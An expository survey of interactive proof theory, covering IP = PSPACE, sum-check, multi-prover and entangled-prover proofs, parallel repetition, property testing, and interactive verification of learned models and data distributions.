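Shamir's own proof instead controlled the degrees by renaming the variables after each "for every", so that no variable passed through more than a few of the doublings. The renaming at most squares the length of the formula. Alexander Shen later replaced it with the simpler degree reduction.

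### Both directions of IP = PSPACE

Shamir's protocol shows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Theorists already knew the converse, that an algorithm with polynomial memory can decide any problem that has an interactive proof. Katz describes the algorithm as a search through a tree of all possible conversations. A finished conversation has the value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. When the prover speaks next, the value is the largest value among the possible continuations, because the best prover would choose that one. When the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities. The value at the start of the tree is the highest acceptance probability any prover can achieve, which is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one.

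The tree is exponentially large, but the algorithm can explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so the search takes exponential time but only polynomial space. Together, the two directions prove the theorem in Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that a polynomial-time verifier with randomness and interaction can check exactly the claims that a polynomial-space algorithm can decide.

The theorem can be read as a statement about games. The claim that White can force a win is a quantified formula of the form "there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is a move for White…". In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, Aaronson retells Steven Rudich's story of a man who says that nobody can beat him at chess when he plays White. A crowd can convince itself that he knows a winning strategy by asking him a short series of random questions, each depending on the last. A win against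 Kasparov would not prove his claim, and no crowd could try every sequence of replies.

Playing random moves against the prover would be ordinary spot-checking, which would almost certainly miss a single rare flaw in the prover's strategy. In the interactive proof, the verifier replaces moves with random field elements that correspond to no position on the board. A false claim about the game then leads to a false claim about a polynomial at nearly every one of these points.

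The game must not last too long, however. Ordinary chess has a fixed size, so researchers study chess on an n × n board to measure how its difficulty grows with n. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) summarises the known results. Deciding whether White can force mate within k moves is PSPACE-complete if k is polynomial in n. If k is exponential in n, or there is no limit, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. An EXPTIME-complete problem has an interactive proof with one prover only if PSPACE contains everything solvable in exponential time, which most theorists doubt.

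### What the honest prover must be able to compute

Sum-check keeps the verifier's work light by leaving the heavy computation to the honest prover, whose first message already requires a sum over half of all assignments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about the training of language models, uses a standard method to avoid repeating this work. The prover stores tables of values for all 2ⁿ assignments and combines pairs of entries after each challenge, which halves the tables. The total work is then proportional to 2ⁿ, which is about a billion for 30 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100.

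Proving an answer can also require more power than finding it. To convince a verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the sum-check prover must calculate sums over all the assignments at arbitrary points of the field, which is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments. A solver that can only decide whether a formula is satisfiable is not obviously able to do this. In 1990, Babai listed as an open question whether a prover limited to the polynomial hierarchy could prove such claims. PSPACE problems have no comparable gap, because a prover with polynomial memory is enough for any of them.

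In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) argue that interactive proofs lack practical use because their honest provers are naive. Real solvers rarely try every assignment, and many use *binary decision diagrams*, which store a formula as a graph and merge parts that behave identically. Couillard and colleagues found that the polynomials their protocol needs correspond to these diagrams and to intermediate steps in building them. Such a solver can therefore prove its answers with extra work that grows only linearly with the number of nodes it has already built.

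The tool blic was competitive with leading solvers for quantified formulas. Compared with existing written proofs, it exchanged about a tenth as much data, and its verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster, with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. The saving depends on the formula, because some diagrams still grow exponentially.

The language-model tests by Shu and colleagues show how much a prover can depend on such structure. Each test case has a special structure that permits a fast solution, which the researchers hide from the model. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9 of the 40 multi-round cases without help, and 22 when a prompt explained how the case was constructed and suggested a strategy. General advice about the type of problem left the score at 9. For large circuits arranged in layers, a protocol developed after sum-check keeps the honest prover's work close to that of the original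 computation.

The protocol depends on the verifier computing g(5, 7, 2) without help in the last step, and for that it needs the formula written out. Knowing only whether each assignment satisfies the formula is not enough, so the method fails if part of the formula is an oracle that can be queried only on zeros and ones. A similar problem arises in *zkLLMPoT*, where g depends on large tables of the prover's private data. There, sum-check ends with claims about the value of each table's polynomial at a random point, and the verifier needs another method to check them.

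## Questioning two provers who cannot communicate

If the polynomial in sum-check depends on a table too large for the verifier to read, a prover has to supply the entries used in the last step. A single prover could make up each entry to suit the questions it has already been asked. Questioning a second prover separately makes this much harder.

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, introduced this model and compared it to checking the joint alibi of two suspects. The suspects may have worked on their story for a long time, but the police question them in separate rooms and ask things they could not foresee. Likewise, the provers can agree on any strategy and share random strings beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can send the other a message or see what the verifier asks the other. Soundness must hold against every pair of provers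 who follow these rules. *MIP* is the class of problems that have such proofs, with any number of provers. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can prove everything that a larger number can.

### Separation in place of cryptography

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced two-prover proofs to build zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP without assuming that secure encryption exists. The proofs needed a *commitment*, which fixes a prover's message before the verifier learns it. In their construction, one prover commits to a bit and the other reveals it.

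The provers share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. To obtain a commitment to a bit m, the verifier sends the first prover a random bit c. The prover replies with r + m modulo 3 if c is 0, and with −r + m modulo 3 if c is 1. The verifier doesn't know r, so the reply is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reveals no information about m. To reveal the bit, the second prover sends r, and the verifier computes m.

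Suppose m = 0 and r = 1, but the provers later want to claim that m was 1. If c was 0, the first prover's reply was 1, and the second prover has to say that r was 0. If c was 1, the reply was 2, and the second prover has to say that r was 2. The second prover never saw c and the first cannot pass it on, so the lie succeeds half the time. Committing to the same bit twenty times reduces the chance to less than one in a million.

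### The clause-variable game

A simple game shows how cross-checking catches a false claim. The provers claim that some assignment satisfies every clause of a formula in which each clause has three different variables. The verifier picks a random clause and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of the three at random and asks the second prover for only that variable's value. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the shared variable.

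If the claim is true, the provers agree on a satisfying assignment beforehand and always pass. Suppose instead that at most a fraction 1 − e of the clauses can be satisfied at once. Shared random strings don't help the provers, because some fixed string does at least as well as the average over all strings. So we can assume that each prover's answer depends only on its question. The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its answers form one fixed assignment, which violates at least a fraction e of the clauses.

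When the verifier picks a violated clause, the first prover can either repeat the second prover's values, which do not satisfy the clause, or change at least one of the three. If it changes any, the verifier asks the second prover about a changed variable with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore win with probability at most 1 − e/3.

The smallest example has three variables and all eight possible clauses on them, from "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" to "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so e = 1/8 and the provers win with probability at most 23/24. They can reach this limit if the second prover always answers "true" and the first does the same except on the clause with three negations, where it answers that x₁ is false. The verifier catches them only if it picks that clause and then x₁, which happens with probability 1/24. It needs 325 sequential rounds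 to reduce the soundness error below one in a million.

A single prover who answered both questions would pass every time, because it could choose values that satisfy the clause and then repeat one of them when asked about the variable.

The game has the same weakness as plain spot-checking. If only one clause in a million has to fail, e is one in a million and the provers nearly always win. The game is useful only for formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, and the PCP theorem later supplies such formulas.

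### From adaptive answers to a fixed table

In the game, the second prover's answers form a table that it cannot adjust to suit the first prover's question. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved the general result in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The problems in MIP are exactly those for which a randomized polynomial-time verifier can check a claim by querying an untrusted oracle, whose answers to all possible questions are fixed in advance. A single prover is harder to check than such an oracle because its answers can depend on earlier questions.

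To replace an oracle with two provers, the verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one of them at random and asks the second prover. The second prover's possible answers in that round form a fixed table. If the first prover always follows the table, it does no better than an oracle would. If it departs from the table on even one of q questions, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/q. With 100 questions per round, and a negligible chance that any fixed table passes, about 1,400 rounds reduce the soundness error below one in a million. (Rewinding a single prover to an earlier state can take the place of the second one, as in the protocols for human judgement described later.)

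Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, point out that this remains sound even if the provers talk to each other between rounds. They may bring a new table to each round, but the chance of catching them in that round does not depend on what happened before.

### MIP = NEXP

Fortnow and colleagues also showed that every problem in MIP lies in NEXP. A table of answers to all the verifier's possible questions has at most exponential length, so it can serve as a certificate. An exponential-time algorithm can check the table by running the verifier on every sequence of coin tosses. With one prover, searching the tree of conversations needs only polynomial memory. That search does not work for two provers because it picks the best reply in each branch separately, while a prover who hears the same questions in two branches must answer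 the same way in both.

Babai and colleagues proved the converse, that every problem in NEXP has a proof with two provers. Checking a certificate for a NEXP problem amounts to checking that an assignment satisfies a formula with exponentially many variables and clauses. The verifier can't read the whole formula, but it can quickly compute any particular clause. The provers supply the assignment as a table A with 2^s entries, where s is the number of bits in each variable's label.

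Picking clauses at random would almost certainly miss a single violated one. The verifier therefore asks for a table that also covers points with coordinates other than 0 and 1. The extended table must be *multilinear*, meaning that its values come from a polynomial in which no variable appears to a power above 1. For example, suppose four variables are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11 and have the values 1, 0, 0 and 1. If u and v are the two digits of the label, the only multilinear polynomial with these values is 1 − u − v + 2uv, which is 8 at the point (2, 3). Changing the last value to 0 turns the polynomial into 1 − u − v + uv, which is 2 at that point. The two polynomials differ wherever neither u nor v is zero, so changing one entry of the original table changes most of the extended one.

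The verifier then uses sum-check on an expression that is zero if a clause holds and positive if it does not. The expression is a sum of squares of ordinary integers, so violations cannot cancel out, and its total over all clauses is zero only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Sum-check reduces the claim about this total to a claim about one random point, which the verifier checks by looking up three entries of the extended table.

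The argument works only if the table agrees with a multilinear polynomial almost everywhere, and Babai and colleagues devised a test that checks this with random queries. The two provers replace the table by the method above. The first prover conducts the whole sum-check and answers all the table questions, and the verifier repeats one of those questions to the second prover.

The result surprised theorists because Fortnow and colleagues had found evidence against it, an oracle relative to which even some "no" answers to NP problems have no multi-prover proof. Their example is the claim that the oracle answers "yes" to every string of length n. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and a polynomial-time verifier is unlikely to query the one string that might be an exception, whatever the provers tell it. MIP = NEXP therefore does not *relativise*, which means it can fail when all parties have access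 to an oracle. The proof relies on sum-check, which does not work for arbitrary oracles.

Theorists had long known that NEXP contains problems outside NP. Two provers can therefore convince a verifier who flips coins of claims that have no short certificates. Nobody has shown that a single prover can do this. For problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time, honest provers need no more than exponential time. For the rest of NEXP they may need more time, because a true claim can have many certificates and both provers must base their answers on the same one.

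### Playing many copies at once

Sending each prover all its questions in one message would be faster than running hundreds of rounds in sequence. With a single prover, parallel runs reduce the error as much as successive ones. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in an early version of their paper that this was also true with several provers, but then found a counterexample and withdrew the claim.

Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* gives a variation that is easy to check by hand. The verifier sends one bit to Alice and one to Bob, choosing (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, and each replies with a bit. If both receive 0, exactly one of them must answer 1. If one of them receives 1, the other must answer 0. Only the replies to a 0 matter. If both players answer 0 to a 0, they lose on (0,0). If Alice answers 1 to a 0, they lose on (0,1), and if Bob does, they lose on (1,0). So no strategy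 wins more than 2/3 of the time.

Now the verifier plays two copies at once, with independent questions, and the players have to win both. Two independent games would be won with probability 4/9. But suppose that Alice and Bob each use the question from the second copy as their answer in the first, and the question from the first copy as their answer in the second:

| Questions in copy 1 | Copy 2: (0,0) | Copy 2: (0,1) | Copy 2: (1,0) |
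|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | lose both | win both | win both |
| (0,1) | win both | win both | lose both |
| (1,0) | win both | lose both | win both |

The provers win in six of the nine equally likely cases, so the second copy does not reduce their chances. Their strategy wins each copy no more often than before, but it makes them lose both copies in the same cases. In the original counterexample by Fortnow and colleagues, the best chance of winning is 1/2 for one copy and at least 3/8 for two, instead of (1/2)² = 1/4.

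In 1998 Ran Raz proved that the winning probability nevertheless falls exponentially in the long run for every two-player game that the players cannot win with certainty. Holenstein simplified the proof and gave an explicit bound. If the best chance of winning one copy is v, and there are |A| and |B| possible answers for the two players, the chance of winning all n copies is at most

(1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(n / log₂(|A||B|)).

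The proof works by contradiction. If the players won all n copies too often, then after winning some of them they would win another, copy j, with probability clearly above v. They could use this to play a single game by treating its questions as those of copy j and making up the questions for the other copies. This is difficult because they have to make up matching questions without communicating, and the questions have to fit the assumption that they have already won some of the copies. Holenstein shows that shared random strings let them do this almost perfectly for some copy j. The players would then win the single game with probability above v, which is impossible.

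For the game with value 2/3, the formula guarantees an error below one in a million only with about 4.5 million parallel copies, while 35 successive rounds are enough. Holenstein notes that a more careful analysis would improve the constant 6000. The dependence on the number of possible answers is harder to avoid, since Feige and Verbitsky found games that need more copies as the number of answers grows.

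Much less is known about games with more players. Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues proved in *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* that, for certain games with three or more players, the chance of winning all n copies falls at least as fast as 1/log log … log n, with a fixed number of logarithms. This bound shrinks extremely slowly, but earlier bounds for such games were even weaker.

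### Provers who share entanglement

Provers who cannot communicate can still share *entangled* particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that shared random strings cannot reproduce. Entanglement does not let the provers send messages, so it doesn't break the model's rules, but it can make them more likely to convince the verifier.

The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends each player an independent random bit. The players must give different answers if both bits are 1, and the same answer otherwise. If they always answer 0, they win with probability 3/4. No fixed strategy can do better, because any strategy that wins the three cases requiring the same answer also gives the same answer when both bits are 1, and so loses that case. Players who share entangled particles can win with probability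 1/2 + 1/(2√2), about 85%.

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, explain that entanglement may let cheating provers pass a test that was sound without it, but also gives honest provers new strategies. A 2012 result showed that the protocol for NEXP can be made sound against entangled provers, so the class *MIP\**, in which the provers may share entanglement, contains NEXP.

Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* equals RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can confirm if it runs for long enough. The most famous of these is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. Ji and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any program into a two-player game. If the program stops, entangled players have strategies that win with probability 1, or as close to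 1 as they like. If it runs forever, no strategy wins more than half the time. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore become convinced that a program stops, however long the program takes to do so.

The proof begins with a list of simple games in which the verifier runs the program itself, for n steps in the n-th game. A *compression* procedure then produces a new list whose n-th game does the work of the old game number 2ⁿ, while keeping the verifier's work manageable. For n = 10, the original game covers 10 steps, the compressed game covers 1,024, and a second compression covers about 10³⁰⁸. Ji and colleagues define a list of games that is already its own compression, so its games cover every number of steps. Each compression also increases the entanglement the players need to win more than half the time, and if the program never stops, no finite amount is enough.

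The provers can show that a program stops, but no protocol of this kind lets them show that an arbitrary program runs forever, so this does not solve the halting problem. No computable formula bounds the entanglement that honest provers need. If one did, an algorithm could search all strategies up to that size and decide whether the program stops. The theorem also settled questions outside computer science. For example, it gave a negative answer to a problem about infinite-dimensional algebras that Alain Connes posed in 1976.

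### Parallel repetition with entanglement

For a long time, Raz's theorem had no counterpart for entangled players. In *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games*, Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen (2015) avoided the problem by changing the game to an *anchored* one, in which the verifier sometimes replaces a player's question with a blank and accepts automatically when it does. This makes a single copy easier to win, but the chance of winning every copy falls exponentially with the number of copies. Anchoring was enough for most applications, but it left open how repetition affects the original game.

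*A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* (Yuen, 2016) gave the first proof that the chance of winning all n copies of any entangled game goes to zero as n grows, unless the players can win one copy with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The bound falls roughly like n^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes over 10,000 times as many copies.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof of exponential decay for all finite two-player entangled games. An internal version of the company's model Astra found the argument and then wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Finding the solutions to all ten problems in the announcement took computation worth about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, states the bound. If the best chance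 of winning one copy is 1 − ε, the chance of winning n copies is at most

exp(−c ε¹³ n / (ε + ln(|A||B|))),

where c is a positive constant that is the same for every game.

The exponent 13 makes the bound very weak for games that the players can almost always win. Two weeks later, Song (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, reduced it to 3, the exponent in Holenstein's bound for players without entanglement. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of copies needed by a factor of ten billion. *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a proof on Anthropic's website, establishes exponential decay differently, by turning strategies for the original game into strategies for the anchored one. It does not give explicit constants.

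Yuen had worked on the problem for years as a student and wrote about OpenAI's proof the day after its release. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he presumes the proof is correct and says it starts where his own paper stopped. But he could not see why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else it might prove, and he writes that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. He also complains that the write-up explains routine definitions at length but introduces the central idea deep in the paper, without comment.

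### What separation has to prevent

If the provers can communicate freely, they are effectively one prover and the extra soundness disappears. In the clause-variable game, the first prover can tell the second which clause it received, and they can then pass the verifier's test on every formula, even an unsatisfiable one.

Even a single bit of communication between the provers can be enough to fool the verifier. In the example with eight clauses, the second prover only needs to know whether the verifier picked the clause with three negations. If so, it answers "false" for x₁ and "true" for the other variables. Otherwise, it answers "true" for every variable. The provers now win every time instead of 23 times out of 24, so more rounds don't help the verifier.

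One prover can pass the bit to the other without sending it a message. If the verifier waits for the first prover's reply before questioning the second, the first can signal by replying late. Babai and colleagues rule out such signals by fixing in advance who sends each message and when. The verifier also has to avoid revealing one prover's question through what it asks the other.

Ben-Or and colleagues imagined a bank customer who proves their identity with two cards, and a machine that ensures the cards cannot communicate once inserted. Distance can also enforce the separation. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so provers that far apart cannot consult each other if they must answer within half a millisecond. Distance does not remove entanglement they shared beforehand, so the protocol must also be sound against provers who use it.

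The verifier cannot reliably tell from the provers' answers whether they have communicated, because colluding provers can imitate honest ones. A protocol that remained sound even when the provers communicated would be less powerful than one that assumes they cannot. One prover could play both parts, so the protocol would amount to an ordinary interactive proof, which by Shamir's theorem can only prove claims in PSPACE.

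## Testing a large table or data set from a few samples

The two-prover protocol for NEXP relies on a test of whether an enormous table agrees with a multilinear polynomial almost everywhere. *Property testing* is the study of such tests, which read only a small part of an object.

A property is a set of objects, such as all tables that contain only zeros. An object is *ε-far* from the property if giving it the property requires changing more than a fraction ε of its entries. *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) builds on a definition in which a tester accepts every object that has the property and rejects every object that is ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. The tester may give either answer for any other object.

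This gap is necessary because the tester reads so little of the table. Plain spot-checking almost certainly misses a single nonzero entry out of a billion, but accepting such a table is not a mistake, because the tester isn't required to detect a single wrong entry.

### The linearity test

Testing whether a table is all zeros is easy because each entry is right or wrong by itself. Most properties depend instead on how the entries relate to each other. For example, a function f from n-bit strings to single bits is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, with addition modulo 2 in each position. Every linear function is the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, but its table has 2ⁿ entries, and the tester is not given the subset.

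Around 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld analysed the obvious test of whether a table f is linear, which picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks that the first two add up to the third. A linear table always passes, and the harder part is proving that a table far from linear often fails.

Bellare, Coppersmith, Håstad, Kiwi and Sudan later found a short proof that if the table f differs from the nearest linear function on a fraction δ of inputs, it passes the test with probability at most 1 − δ. For each linear function L, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the share on which it differs. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of the c's add up to 1, and that f passes with probability 1/2 plus half the sum of the cubes of the c's. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, which equals the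 largest c. Since the largest c is 1 − 2δ, f passes with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)/2 = 1 − δ.

The function "x₁ and x₂" has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. It differs from the all-zero function in one entry out of four, and no linear function is closer. The function fails the test when x and y are different and neither is 00, because the three reads then cover all the nonzero inputs and exactly one of them returns 1. This happens for 6 of the 16 pairs, or 37.5%, which is more than the guaranteed minimum of 25%.

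A table that differs from every linear function in at least 10% of its entries passes one test with probability at most 90%, and passes 44 independent tests with probability at most 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%. Those tests read 132 entries, however long the table is. A table for 30-bit inputs has about a billion entries. If only one of them is wrong, the chance that the 132 reads include it is about one in eight million.

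### Recovering the right value of an entry

The verifier can work around wrong entries even though the test doesn't locate them. Suppose f differs from a linear function L on 10% of inputs, and the verifier needs L(x) for a particular x, where f may be wrong. It picks a random y, reads f(y) and f(x + y), and adds them. If both entries are correct, the sum is L(y) + L(x + y) = L(x).

Each of y and x + y is uniformly random on its own, so each read hits a wrong entry with probability 10%, and the sum is right at least 80% of the time. The majority answer from 15 attempts is wrong less than 0.5% of the time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this *self-correction* to turn a program that computes a linear function correctly on most inputs into one that is reliable on every input.

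Self-correction works as long as f differs from a linear function on less than 25% of inputs. The table for "x₁ and x₂" is exactly 25% away. For the input 11, the four choices of y give 1, 0, 0 and 1, a tie. Three linear functions are equally close to this table, and they don't all give the same value for 11. A verifier can also check an encoded proof by testing its table and then reading it only through self-correction, since one read of a linear table can test a random combination of many equations at once, as in *the PCP Theorem in Lean*.

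### The low-degree test

A similar test works for polynomials of higher degree over a finite field. Along a straight line, a polynomial of total degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable. Rubinfeld and Sudan's test picks a random point x and a random step h, and reads the table at the d + 2 points x, x + h, ..., x + (d + 1)h. It then checks whether some polynomial of degree at most d fits all the values. Some such polynomial always fits any d + 1 values, so the test needs one more value to detect an error.

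For d = 2 the check is

f(x) − 3f(x + h) + 3f(x + 2h) − f(x + 3h) = 0.

For the polynomial uv, starting at the point (1, 2) with step (1, 1), the four values are 2, 6, 12 and 20, and 2 − 3 × 6 + 3 × 12 − 20 = 0. If the table has 13 instead of 12, the result is 3 and the test fails.

Over a large enough prime field, a table at distance δ from every polynomial of degree d fails a test with probability at least δ/2 or 1/(2(d + 2)²), whichever is smaller. For d = 2 and a distance of 10%, this bound is 1/32, so 146 tests with 584 reads detect the problem with 99% probability. The bound does not depend on the number of variables. Self-correction also uses lines. To recover the value at x, the verifier reads d + 1 other points on a random line through x and extrapolates.

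### A graph property that is easy to test

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron extended property testing to graphs in the 1990s. They treated a graph with n vertices as an n × n table that records which pairs of vertices are joined by an edge. One property they studied is being *bipartite*, meaning that the vertices can be split into two groups with no edge inside either group.

The tester picks a random set U of about 1/ε vertices and about 1/ε² random pairs of other vertices. It checks whether each pair is joined by an edge and which members of U are neighbours of the vertices in the pairs. It rejects if no split of the vertices into two groups puts the ends of every edge it has seen in different groups. This takes about 1/ε³ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 10%, that is on the order of a thousand queries, whether the graph has ten thousand vertices or a billion.

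U can be split into two groups in 2^|U| ways. Each split determines which groups the neighbours of U must join, and U is large enough that nearly every vertex with many edges is a neighbour. If the graph is ε-far from bipartite, each split leaves so many edges inside a group that a random pair of vertices is one of them with probability about ε. About |U|/ε random pairs are therefore enough to expose a contradiction in every split.

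The result depends on measuring distance as the fraction of table entries that must change. In a graph with a million vertices that each have 100 neighbours, only one table entry in 10,000 records an edge. Deleting all the edges makes the graph bipartite, so by this measure every such graph is close to bipartite. A tester for such sparse graphs has to measure distance relative to the number of edges, and then needs far more queries.

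### A property that is hard to test

Consider the table of a one-variable polynomial over a field with n elements, where the degree may be as high as d = n/2. Any d + 1 values fit exactly one polynomial of degree at most d. A tester that reads d + 1 entries of a randomly chosen polynomial therefore gets independent random values, as it would from a completely random table, which is almost certainly far from every such polynomial. Goldreich states that testing this property takes d + 2 queries, which is about half the table, or 500,002 entries in a table of a million.

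### Adding a prover

In *Interactive proofs of proximity*, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) let the tester question an untrusted prover who has read the whole object. The tester must still reject every object that is ε-far from the property, whatever the prover does.

In a crude version, the prover sends a copy of the entire table. The verifier checks that the copy has the property and compares it with the real table at a small multiple of 1/ε random positions. This takes few queries but a lot of communication. Rothblum and colleagues found a protocol that can reduce the communication by making more queries. It works for every property in *NC*, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The number of queries multiplied by the number of bits the prover sends is roughly n, the size of the table. Ignoring smaller factors, a table with a trillion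 entries could take a million queries and a million bits, or ten thousand queries and a hundred million bits. Being a polynomial of degree at most n/2 is also a property in NC, so with a prover's help the verifier no longer needs to read half the table to test it.

The trade-off comes from the two stages of the protocol. As in the proof for NEXP, the verifier treats the table x as part of the larger table of a low-degree polynomial. In the first stage, the prover and verifier reduce the claim that x has the property to claims about this polynomial's values at random points. The verifier cannot compute these values, because each depends on all of x. It also cannot rely on a single point, because some other table very close to x might give the claimed value there.

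The verifier therefore uses enough points that, if x is far from having the property, no table within distance η of x fits all the claims. The number of tables within that distance grows exponentially with about ηn, so the verifier needs about ηn points, and the communication grows in proportion. The verifier can then detect with about 1/η queries that x is at least η-far from every table that fits the claims. The product of the communication and the number of queries is therefore about n.

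The second stage must do this check without the prover sending all of x. Goldreich explains it with a simple version that arranges the table in a square. The prover sends the values that the claims require from each row. The verifier then asks for a random combination of some rows, checks that it fits those values, and compares a few of its entries with x. This version uses about n^(3/4) queries and as much communication. Repeating the row-combining step before the final comparison reduces both to about √n.

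Rothblum and colleagues also proved that some properties in NC need at least about √n queries and bits of communication in total if each side sends only one message. Goldreich adds that, under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, the number of queries multiplied by the number of bits cannot be much less than n for some properties in NC.

For some properties, a prover can reduce the number of samples far more. One example is bipartiteness of sparse graphs in which random walks quickly reach every part. As with graph non-isomorphism, the verifier makes a random choice that it hides from the prover. It takes a random walk, tells the prover where the walk started and ended, and asks whether the number of steps was even or odd. In a bipartite graph, the two endpoints determine the answer. If the graph is far from bipartite, odd and even walks have nearly the same chance of ending at any given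 vertex, so the prover has to guess.

A prover doesn't make a single wrong entry easier to find. If a table should contain only zeros but one entry is 1, the verifier has to read that entry to notice the error, and a dishonest prover will not point it out. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) accept this limitation in *How to Avoid Debate* by considering robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of an oracle's answers change.

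### Checking a learned model

A tester can choose which entries to read, but someone who buys a trained model can often only draw random examples of the data it is meant for. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues asked whether such a buyer can check the model with fewer examples than it would take to train one.

The prover supplies a model and claims that its error rate on new examples is at most ε above the lowest error rate in some agreed class of models. If the verifier already knows that the class contains an almost perfect model, it only has to measure the supplied model's error rate. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large the class is.

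Usually the buyer has no such knowledge. It can measure that the model is wrong 15% of the time, but this could be excellent or terrible compared with other models in the class. The prover has to show that no other model in the class does much better.

Suppose the class contains, for each t, the rule "answer 1 if the number is at least t, and 0 otherwise". The prover points out that 15% of all examples are numbers below 3 with the label 1, and another 15% are numbers of 5 or more with the label 0. A rule with t up to 5 gets all of the second group wrong, and a rule with a larger t gets all of the first group wrong. Every rule therefore has an error rate of at least 15%. The verifier needs only a few examples to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

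Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to a class whose models combine d separate thresholds. The prover gives a pair of groups for each threshold. Checking the pairs one by one would take at least d examples, so the verifier instead tests whether the errors as a whole are distributed as the prover claims. This takes about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning takes about d. If d is a million, the verifier needs on the order of a thousand examples.

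The guarantee is weaker than the original goal, since it allows an error rate of up to twice the lowest in the class, plus ε. Without a prover, learning a model to this weaker standard still takes about d examples, and so does estimating the lowest error rate in the class. The saving therefore comes from the prover's help.

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes later work by Shafer and Mutreja that removed the factor of two for some classes, using about √d/ε^2.5 examples. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of labels. Shafer and Mutreja also proved that the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² examples. Learning takes about d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the dependence on d to its square root but no further.

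A verifier can also work with a weaker kind of data. Goldwasser and colleagues studied functions that combine a small number of parities, a broad class that includes small decision trees. A learner who can choose inputs and ask for their labels can find the relevant parities efficiently. Theorists believe this is infeasible from random examples alone if some labels are wrong.

In their protocol, the verifier runs the learning algorithm itself and asks the prover for the label of each input the algorithm chooses. It arranges these questions so that its own random examples already contain the answers to a random subset of them. The prover cannot tell which answers the verifier can check, so it risks being caught if it lies often. The result assumes uniformly distributed inputs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops more general tools for verifying learned Boolean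 functions.

For some classes of models, checking takes about as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one such class from random functions on about d² inputs. Each function outputs 0 on exactly half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. If the correct label is always 1, the best model is the one whose zeros fall on the inputs that occur least often. To check a claim about which model this is, the verifier has to learn a great deal about how often the inputs occur. This takes about d examples, the same number as learning up to a logarithmic factor.

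These protocols check the quality of the model, not how the seller trained it. A proof that the seller ran the agreed training program would not reveal poor training data or that training got stuck on a bad solution. But even the best model in a badly chosen class can be useless.

### Proving facts about a distribution

A buyer may also want to check claims about data before anyone trains a model on it. Suppose each record has one of N possible values. The prover might make a claim about the number of values that occur, the *entropy* (a measure of how unpredictable a record is), or the distance from the uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. Without a prover, estimating any of these quantities takes about N/log N samples. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) proved that about √N samples are enough to verify a claim about any of them.

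Their two-message protocol covers every property that depends only on how many values have each probability, not on which values they are. A short list of these counts, with the probabilities rounded, contains all the relevant information about the distribution. The original protocol's honest prover was slow, but *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, a 2023 paper by the same researchers, reduced its running time to a polynomial in N.

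No protocol for these claims can use many fewer than √N samples. Suppose N is a million, and one distribution is uniform while another uses only a secretly chosen half of the values. Until a value repeats, samples from either distribution are just a list of different random values. With a million equally likely values, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 1,180 samples.

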